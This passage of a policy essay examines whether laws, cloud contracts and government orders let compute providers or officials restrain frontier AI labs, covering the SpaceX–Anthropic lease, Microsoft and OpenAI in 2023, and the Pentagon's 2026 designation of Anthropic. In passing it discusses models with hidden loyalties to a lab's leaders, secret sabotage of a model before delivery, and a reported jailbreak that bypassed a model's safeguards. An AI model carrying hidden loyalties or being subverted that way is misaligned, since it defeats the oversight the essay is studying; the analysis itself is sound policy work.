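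The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Under the House bill, Commerce could control remote access to an item after finding that its use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a companion bill in the Senate in December 2025 (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. At the end of July 2026 the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defence bill.

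In November 2026, before Congress acted, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the agency has settled its final form, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement applies to the chips, which Commerce already controls, so the rule may not need the new statute.

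For those companies, an official outside the lab can refuse a training run before it begins, and the data centre risks penalties for ignoring the refusal. American labs are not subject to this check. The Remote Access Security Act would not change that, since it covers access by a "foreign person". Under that definition, Commerce might one day be able to stop a French lab from renting American chips, but it could not use the same power against OpenAI or Anthropic.

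*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Providers may need that permission because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies offering computing services to the public may tell the government about their customers. The bill would not help a provider that had concerns about an American lab. The Chip Security Act, also in Congress, addresses the location of exported chips.

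### Where the law stands in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own.

| Law | In effect | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
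| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |

All four put their duties on developers, and none gives a compute provider a new power to refuse a training run. SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, kept the plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the duties on private operators.

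The EU's law comes closest to a government veto. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a training run before it ends. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market, which would hurt a company that wants customers but have little effect on leaders who meant to keep the model for themselves.

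American providers can still refuse to serve a lab, because a company may generally choose its customers and a cloud contract may allow it to suspend one. But the law doesn't require them to refuse, give a regulator the power to order a refusal, or protect a provider whose customer sues.

### Could a law compel providers to watch or refuse?

A law that went further would meet objections under the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches apply most directly to monitoring. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect bank customers' privacy in the records their bank keeps about them, and a lab's cloud bills look much like bank records. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed that principle for phone location records because such records reveal so much about a person's life. A company renting chips would struggle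 to claim the same protection for records of its chip-hours, though detailed readings that reveal a model's design might be a harder case.

Compute providers also have rights when the government demands their records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to go to a neutral judge first. SB 1047 might have been open to the same objection, since it required operators to produce records "upon request" and fined them for violations. Legislators could easily fix this by letting operators challenge a request before any penalty applied.

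Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist on grounds of trade secrecy and security even if the monitoring touches no personal data. They cite Apple's 2016 fight against an FBI demand for help opening a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the courts could settle whether it could compel Apple to help. Bernabei and colleagues suggest collecting very little, such as whether a run has passed a threshold, and note that the labs had already promised to share safety information with the government. Those promises mostly concerned misuse by outsiders, so they are weak evidence of how a lab would respond to an order aimed at its own leaders.

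The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 is a closer precedent for a shutdown duty. It requires telephone companies to build in the means to carry out wiretaps, which they may use only with lawful authority, usually a court order. Congress could require an off switch for clusters on the same terms. SB 1047 required cluster operators to have the means to shut down but did not spell out what legal order a shutdown would need.

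A lab might also argue that training a model is a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but how far that protection extends to training is unsettled. A rule based on the number of operations is reasonably defensible because it applies regardless of what the model will say. A regulator would have a much weaker defence for blocking a training run because of the model's expected political opinions.

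Due process would require the government to notify a lab and give it a hearing before shutting it down, or promptly afterwards in an emergency. A veto could still work, because a judge can issue a temporary order within days and a frontier run takes weeks. Giving the judge evidence of what the run was for would be harder.

Critics also object that state laws let one state regulate machines in another, and the coalition against SB 1047 warned of inconsistent rules across states. The Supreme Court was fairly tolerant of such out-of-state effects in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law that applied to pork from animals raised elsewhere. Congress could still override state laws.

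These constitutional limits apply to governments, and to companies only when they act on a government's behalf. A provider that cuts off a lab on its own initiative has to give the lab a hearing only if their contract requires one.

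## SpaceX and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI: leverage held by contract

American law doesn't require compute providers to refuse a lab, but a provider can reserve the right to refuse when it signs a lease. In May 2026 Elon Musk said publicly that his company SpaceX had reserved such a right over Anthropic. Microsoft had more leverage than this over OpenAI in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's position as a compute provider helped Altman return.

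### The Colossus lease

SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, which built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. By spring 2026 xAI had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity.

Both companies had commercial reasons for the deal. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Anthropic's revenue and usage were growing at an eightyfold annual rate when it had planned for tenfold, while xAI was using only about 11% of its chips' potential. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips.

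The price became public on 20 May, when SpaceX filed to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either company could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. About a week later Musk said that SpaceX had made no multi-year commitment and that the deal was a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period on both sides. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quoted posts in which he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight".

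The two accounts can be reconciled. SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, said that neither company could give notice during the first three months. With the 90-day notice period added, the lease had to last at least about 180 days. The companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the first date for giving notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those in the prospectus that Anthropic published in October.

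| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at the full rate | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, under separate agreements |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs at both Colossus sites, so Anthropic was already renting part of the data centre where xAI trains its own models.

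### The right that Musk claimed

On the day of the announcement, Musk wrote that SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, noted that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

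The later filings give no sign of a clause about harm. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from both companies mention only one way to end the agreements, cancellation on 90 days' notice, and set no condition about harm. These terms are summaries, so the full agreements could still contain such a clause. In May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. SpaceX's lawyers replied that it did not have to, because its business was not "substantially dependent" on them.

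Musk may not need the clause, because SpaceX told the regulator in the same reply that either company could cancel on notice "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX can therefore leave for any reason once the initial period ends. A clause about harming humanity would add something only if it let SpaceX act during the initial period, when neither side can give notice, or without waiting 90 days, and nothing public indicates that it does.

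If the clause exists, it has no published definition of harm and names nobody to judge whether harm has occurred. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide for himself and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of surviving two years. His doubts were more about Musk's habit of changing his mind than about the wording of any provision.

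In February Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic", but in May he said he had spent much of the previous week with senior members of its team and was impressed. The meetings were a flawed inspection because the people who reassured him included the leaders an outside veto is supposed to restrain.

The condition in Musk's post also applies too late to be a check on training. It concerns actions by Anthropic's AI, which presumably means a model already trained and in use. A model with a hidden loyalty to a chief executive might do nothing harmful for a year, and the condition would give SpaceX no reason to object while that model was still in training.

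### Ninety days is longer than a training run

If SpaceX became suspicious on the first day of a 58-day training run and gave notice at once, the run would still finish 32 days before the lease ended. As of early December 2026, neither company can give notice before January, so Anthropic can count on the machines until about April, roughly long enough for two such runs in a row.

Colossus 1 is also much bigger than the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. If each of its 220,000 chips performed like an H100 at 40% utilisation, the cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days and about 6.8 × 10²⁶ over a 90-day notice period. The real figure would probably be lower, because the site has several types of chip and SpaceX had trouble using it well. Even at 11% of peak speed, the cluster could complete about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations during the notice period, nearly twice the size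 of training run that American regulators once wanted developers to report.

SpaceX could switch the machines off without notice because it physically controls them. It would then need a defence against a claim for breach of contract, and a judge might order it to restore service. Musk could decide that stopping a dangerous run was worth paying damages. That possibility gives a lab some reason to be careful, but the threat depends on Musk's character, and he has promised not to leave Anthropic stranded.

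A further difficulty is that Anthropic first wanted this compute mainly for inference for Claude subscribers rather than training, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Taking it back would mostly have interrupted service to customers. It might still have slowed training, because Anthropic would have had to choose between disappointing subscribers and moving chips from research to serve them. An ordinary company would dislike both options, but leaders who meant to keep their best model for themselves would readily let subscribers wait.

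### How Anthropic limits a supplier's hold

Anthropic buys compute from many companies. Its October prospectus lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers, besides SpaceX. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud compute, including deals with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. SpaceX's maximum of $120.5 billion is about a quarter of that. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* that a draft of the prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft.

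Having several suppliers does little for a lab whose software runs on only one kind of chip. Anthropic says it spent years building what it calls an orchestration layer, software that decides which jobs run on which chips across its clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD among the chips it covers. The software lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any single supplier. If SpaceX gave 90 days' notice, Anthropic could use that time to move its work elsewhere. It is also arranging data centres of its own.

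PitchBook (2026) estimated in the second quarter of 2026 that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in spare capacity, reorganised systems and slower service. That is about two and a half to four months of rent at the original rate, and the deal has since more than doubled. Moving a half-finished training run to different chips is also harder than choosing where to start a job, because it requires another large cluster to be free at the time.

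SpaceX's share of Anthropic's future spending probably understates how much Anthropic needs SpaceX in the next year or two. Anthropic's commitments to some other suppliers run for up to twenty years, while its payments to SpaceX are all due before the end of 2029. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with the $5.6 billion it spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. Because chips are scarce, Anthropic might not be able to replace that much capacity in 90 days at any price. SpaceX could therefore seriously harm Anthropic's business, even though it could not reliably stop a particular training run.

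In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers are also competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop or sell their own AI. In a shortage they could "prioritize their own compute needs", and they might learn enough from serving Anthropic to "inform their competitive strategies". All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. To exercise a veto, a supplier would have to watch its customer closely, and a lab has legitimate commercial reasons not to want a rival watching it. Measures that protect Anthropic from an unfair supplier would also protect its leaders from a justified refusal to supply compute.

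Several suppliers could work as a check only if they refused together. Anthropic could hardly train a frontier model if Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all cut it off at once. But each would have to believe that the others would keep refusing, since any one of them could gain a very large customer by agreeing to supply Anthropic.

### Microsoft's position in November 2023

OpenAI once had almost none of this protection. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and by 2023 it had promised about $13 billion in all. OpenAI trained its models and served its customers on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's models and the technology behind them. By the tests in the earlier sections, Microsoft had about as much compute leverage as an outside company could have, because OpenAI had no other large cluster to use.

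On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled a nonprofit that controlled the company, and it owed nothing to investors. It told Microsoft only minutes before it told the public. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as cloud computing. According to Forbes, some investors hoped Microsoft would hold back those cloud credits to force the board to reverse its decision.

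There is no good public evidence that Microsoft threatened to do so. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said throughout that the company remained committed to OpenAI, under two successive interim chief executives. Late on Sunday night he announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured the employees that there were jobs for everyone.

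Compute made that threat believable, because hundreds of researchers needed a frontier cluster to continue their work and Microsoft already owned the one they were using. Microsoft also had a licence to much of what they had built. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't deny him access to the staff or the chips. Nadella described Microsoft to the journalist Kara Swisher as "below them, above them, around them", and told her it had the people, compute and data it needed if OpenAI disappeared.

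Altman had his job back by the following Wednesday, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024.

The law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023 to review Sam Altman's dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. It would therefore be too strong to say that Microsoft overruled a safety decision. The old board had also explained the dismissal badly, even to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which would have made it hard for Microsoft to defend. The employees' revolt mattered at least as much as Microsoft's offer, and many employees expected to make a great deal of money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

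The episode still gives reason to doubt that compute providers will restrain a lab's leaders. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to remove Altman and tried to use it, but Microsoft, the lab's compute provider, made that decision much harder to sustain. Microsoft could instead have declined to hire Altman's team and promised the board a steady supply of chips. That would have left the staff with fewer places to go and given the board more time, but it would have put Microsoft's investment at risk.

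### How OpenAI loosened the tie

Microsoft gave up its leverage over OpenAI's training in stages. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate data-centre project with other partners, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft could make the first offer to supply that capacity, but if it declined, OpenAI could go to another provider, so the right did not let Microsoft refuse a training run. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training.

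In October 2025 Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, as part of a restructuring in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A few days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. When Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026, OpenAI already had arrangements with both Amazon and Google (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

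The April change was mostly about selling finished models. According to OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, OpenAI may now offer all its products through any cloud, while Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner" and keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to its models through 2032. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder. The published terms give it no right to approve or refuse a training run. Microsoft might learn more about a new model through the licence than from readings from its machines, but the licence also gives it a reason to want the model finished.

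Like Anthropic, OpenAI wanted more compute than one supplier would provide, on better terms. Each new supplier also made it easier for OpenAI to withstand a refusal from any one of them, whether or not the company intended this.

### What a supplier stands to lose

SpaceX and Microsoft both earn a great deal from the labs they would have to refuse. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that period, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports one analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion. SpaceX doesn't name the customer, but Bloomberg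 has reported that it is Anthropic. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

SpaceX has given a reason to doubt that these sums would keep it from refusing Anthropic compute. In June it told the regulator that if Anthropic left, it could use the chips itself or easily rent them to someone else, because frontier compute was so scarce. During a shortage, then, a supplier might lose little money by refusing a lab. This seems plausible for a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, but few companies could take over one worth $3.1 billion a month, and most of those that could are training frontier models too.

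A supplier doesn't always have a commercial interest in helping the lab's leaders. Musk has said he might want the chips back for his own purposes. Microsoft is now building frontier models and is free to compete with OpenAI, as Sweezy (2026) describes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Either company might welcome a reason to cut off a rival. But that rivalry would give it the same reason to stop a harmless training run as a dangerous one, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a refusal was about safety.

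A lab and its supplier could strengthen the clause by agreeing that the supplier will suspend training at once if a named outside body finds that the lab has broken specified rules. This would remove both the 90-day delay and the supplier's discretion. The two companies could still agree to change or drop the clause later. SpaceX and Anthropic amended their agreements within six months, and Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten theirs repeatedly. A lab's chief executive who wanted to remove the condition would need only the supplier's consent, and could offer to buy more compute in return.

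## The Pentagon's order against doing business with Anthropic

A government can threaten a supplier's other business, even if a lab has bought that supplier's goodwill. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, publicly told every company that does business with the military to stop doing business with Anthropic. Companies covered by the order supplied most of Anthropic's compute. The dispute was over how the military could use finished models, and nobody was trying to stop a training run, but the order is still the best evidence so far of how a state might use a lab's suppliers against it.

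### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

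Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

Pentagon officials objected to limits that went beyond the law and said that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it believed the military had crossed its limits. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises press reports in the court record that identify that operation as the capture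 of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before Hegseth acted, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

A government has a good claim to decide how its armed forces fight, and any customer can refuse a product that comes with conditions. Those are reasons to buy from someone else, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. But on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. He said that if Amodei refused, he would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners, or use the 1950 Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

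### The ban and the narrower letter

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, share a Pentagon cloud contract with Oracle worth up to $9 billion. Nvidia makes many of the chips in their clusters, and its chips also go into systems the military buys. Read literally, the ban would have stopped Nvidia and the three cloud suppliers from selling or renting any chips to Anthropic, which had little compute of its own.

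Hegseth also wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms, so a cloud company that obeyed the ban at once might have cut off the military's own access.

The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. It cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through a global supply chain. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, command or weapons. The secretary may then exclude the supplier's products from those systems, including products that would come through a contractor.

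Section 3252 doesn't let the defense secretary bar contractors from doing unrelated business with a designated supplier. When Amazon rents a cluster to Anthropic, it doesn't put any Anthropic product into a military system, so the formal designation didn't restrict the lab's access to compute.

The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a 2018 procurement law, 41 USC 4713, which defines the risk more broadly but again concerns what goes into government systems. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the restriction into their contracts.

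### How the suppliers answered

By 6 March all three cloud companies had said publicly they would keep offering Claude. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could keep selling Claude to everyone except the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Google said it understood that it could also continue non-defence work with Anthropic. Amazon told customers they could use Claude for anything not connected with the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for an injunction. Nvidia had less to decide, since Anthropic mostly used Nvidia's chips through the companies that own the clusters.

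The cloud companies had strong reasons to read the designation narrowly. All three had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and by October Anthropic had committed to spend, with Amazon and Google each, roughly twelve times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract that four companies share. This financial dependence makes providers poor watchdogs, but in March it also gave these three a reason to resist an order that turned out to have no legal basis.

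The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a joint brief supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations, and other supporting briefs from retired senior officers and from employees of OpenAI and Google.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Congress had assigned review of the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), while an ordinary trial court could hear the rest. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and her injunction, Lin (2026), left it free to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes that remark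 and Michael's reply that her decision was "a disgrace".

If Lin had not suspended Hegseth's ban, it would also have forbidden the Colossus 1 lease in May, since SpaceX launches military satellites.

The government's reasons changed during the case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. By the summer the government had dropped this argument, because undisputed evidence showed that the Pentagon tested each new model before installing it and that Anthropic could not reach the model afterward. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other lab's.

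This concern resembles the worry about hidden loyalties and is sound in principle, but Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage a model. The designation was also a poor remedy for the wider danger, because keeping Claude out of military systems might protect the military from a sabotaged model but would not stop anyone from training one.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the case without a trial. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had also skipped steps that section 3252 requires, including a reasoned decision that no milder measure would do. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the designation,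 he told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial activity, so Lin had little to decide about it.

The government did better in the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. That designation prevented contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas read the law to cover the risk that any person, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably treat that as such a risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract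 term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms.

| Government action | What it barred | Effect on Anthropic's compute | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | None directly | Lin has blocked it |
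| Hegseth's ban, 27 February | Military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Would have cut off its main suppliers | Lin has blocked it, and the government concedes it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic from supplying national security systems | None directly | Lin has set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | None directly | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

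Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a cloud company that runs AI for the military and reserves the right to suspend it on safety grounds might also count as a person who could deny the AI's function. A compute provider that wanted a veto could therefore risk losing its own military contracts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending when he wrote on 20 November. The government appealed against Lin's March injunction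 in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Nobody appears to have appealed against her August judgment so far.

### The export-control order in June

In June the same administration pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction, using export-control powers to make it block access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios reported that the White House acted after an urgent warning from Amazon, which had jailbroken Mythos (bypassed its safeguards) and reached abilities that Amazon considered a threat to national security. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) cites that report alongside Anthropic's reply that the matter involved only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

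The order concerned access to finished models, and there is no public sign that it restricted Anthropic's chips, cloud services or training. It is still relevant to whether compute providers will report a lab to the government. By this account, Amazon did so despite its stake in Anthropic. But Amazon seems to have learned of the problem by trying out the model rather than by monitoring its own machines, and by then the training was over.

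The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the order rushed, opaque and legally dubious, partly because it used export powers to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The article also notes that Anthropic had repeatedly asked for a government authority able to block unsafe models.

### If the suppliers had obeyed at once

Anthropic's evidence of harm concerned customers rather than compute. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the government's measures stayed in place.

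If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had obeyed Hegseth on 27 February, Anthropic would have lost most of the machines it used to train models and serve customers. Lin delayed her injunction for a week, so it took effect on 2 April, 34 days after the ban. A judge would probably have acted sooner if the lab had almost no computers, but even a few days without service would have driven customers away.

The injunction also bound only the government. It would not have required a provider that had already rented Anthropic's chips to another lab to give them back. Anthropic would have had to sue the provider for breach of contract, and the provider could have argued that it was following a Pentagon order. Amodei might well have accepted "all lawful uses" before any court ruled.

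The providers' decision to keep serving Anthropic therefore mattered before any judge had acted. The narrow wording of section 3252 gave their lawyers grounds for that decision, and the injunction later made it safer. They might have chosen differently if Anthropic had been a small customer, or if Congress had given Hegseth the power he claimed.

Courts can do less about pressure that doesn't involve a formal order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the ban by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. Officials could also tell a cloud company privately what they want, and the company might drop a lab before there was any order to challenge.

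The Defense Production Act may offer a more direct route. Hegseth threatened to use it to compel Anthropic to supply its own products, but the Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might try to use that power to take rented chips from one lab and give them to another. No court has ruled on whether the Act allows this.

A law that let officials order compute providers to stop a training run would have to settle two points on which the courts in this case disagreed. Lin held that the government must hear the company before acting unless there is real urgency, while the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterwards. The second, harder point is whether officials must show that a lab's leaders meant harm. That requirement would make it difficult to punish a company for its opinions, but it would also prevent officials from stopping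 leaders who were sincere but reckless. The D.C. Circuit held that motive was irrelevant under the 2018 law. A compute law with the same rule would let officials stop reckless leaders as well as malicious ones, but would also make it easier to use the power against a lab that had merely refused the government's terms.

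## Google's own clusters and OpenAI's own pauses

Hegseth's ban threatened Anthropic because other companies owned most of the machines it used. A similar ban would do much less to Google, which designs its own AI chips and trains its Gemini models on them in its own data centres. Its lab, Google DeepMind, therefore has no outside cloud company that could refuse to serve it. OpenAI rents its clusters, but each time it stopped some of its training in 2026, the decision appears to have come from inside the company.

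### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates how many AI chips each large company owns and converts them to a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The share is uncertain by a few percentage points, because the data miss some owners and an Epoch newsletter put the figure nearer two thirds.

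Google owned the largest share of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts at about 25% of all the compute sold since 2022. Around three quarters of that share is in TPUs, which Google designed itself, so Google's TPUs would make up about 19% of the world's AI compute and its chips from Nvidia and others about 6%. The other large owners rely mainly on Nvidia, but if Nvidia stopped selling to Google, Google would keep everything it has and could go on ordering TPUs.

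Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and mainly own their chips. So does xAI, the only frontier developer that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists as an owner alongside the big cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent, and Epoch AI describes them as almost entirely dependent on the five largest owners. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic have since slightly reduced Anthropic's dependence.

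Google also has a large reserve in the chips it uses for search, advertising and video, and the many it rents to customers, including Anthropic. If Google DeepMind needed more compute for a training run, Google could move chips from those uses without outside permission, as long as its customer contracts allowed it.

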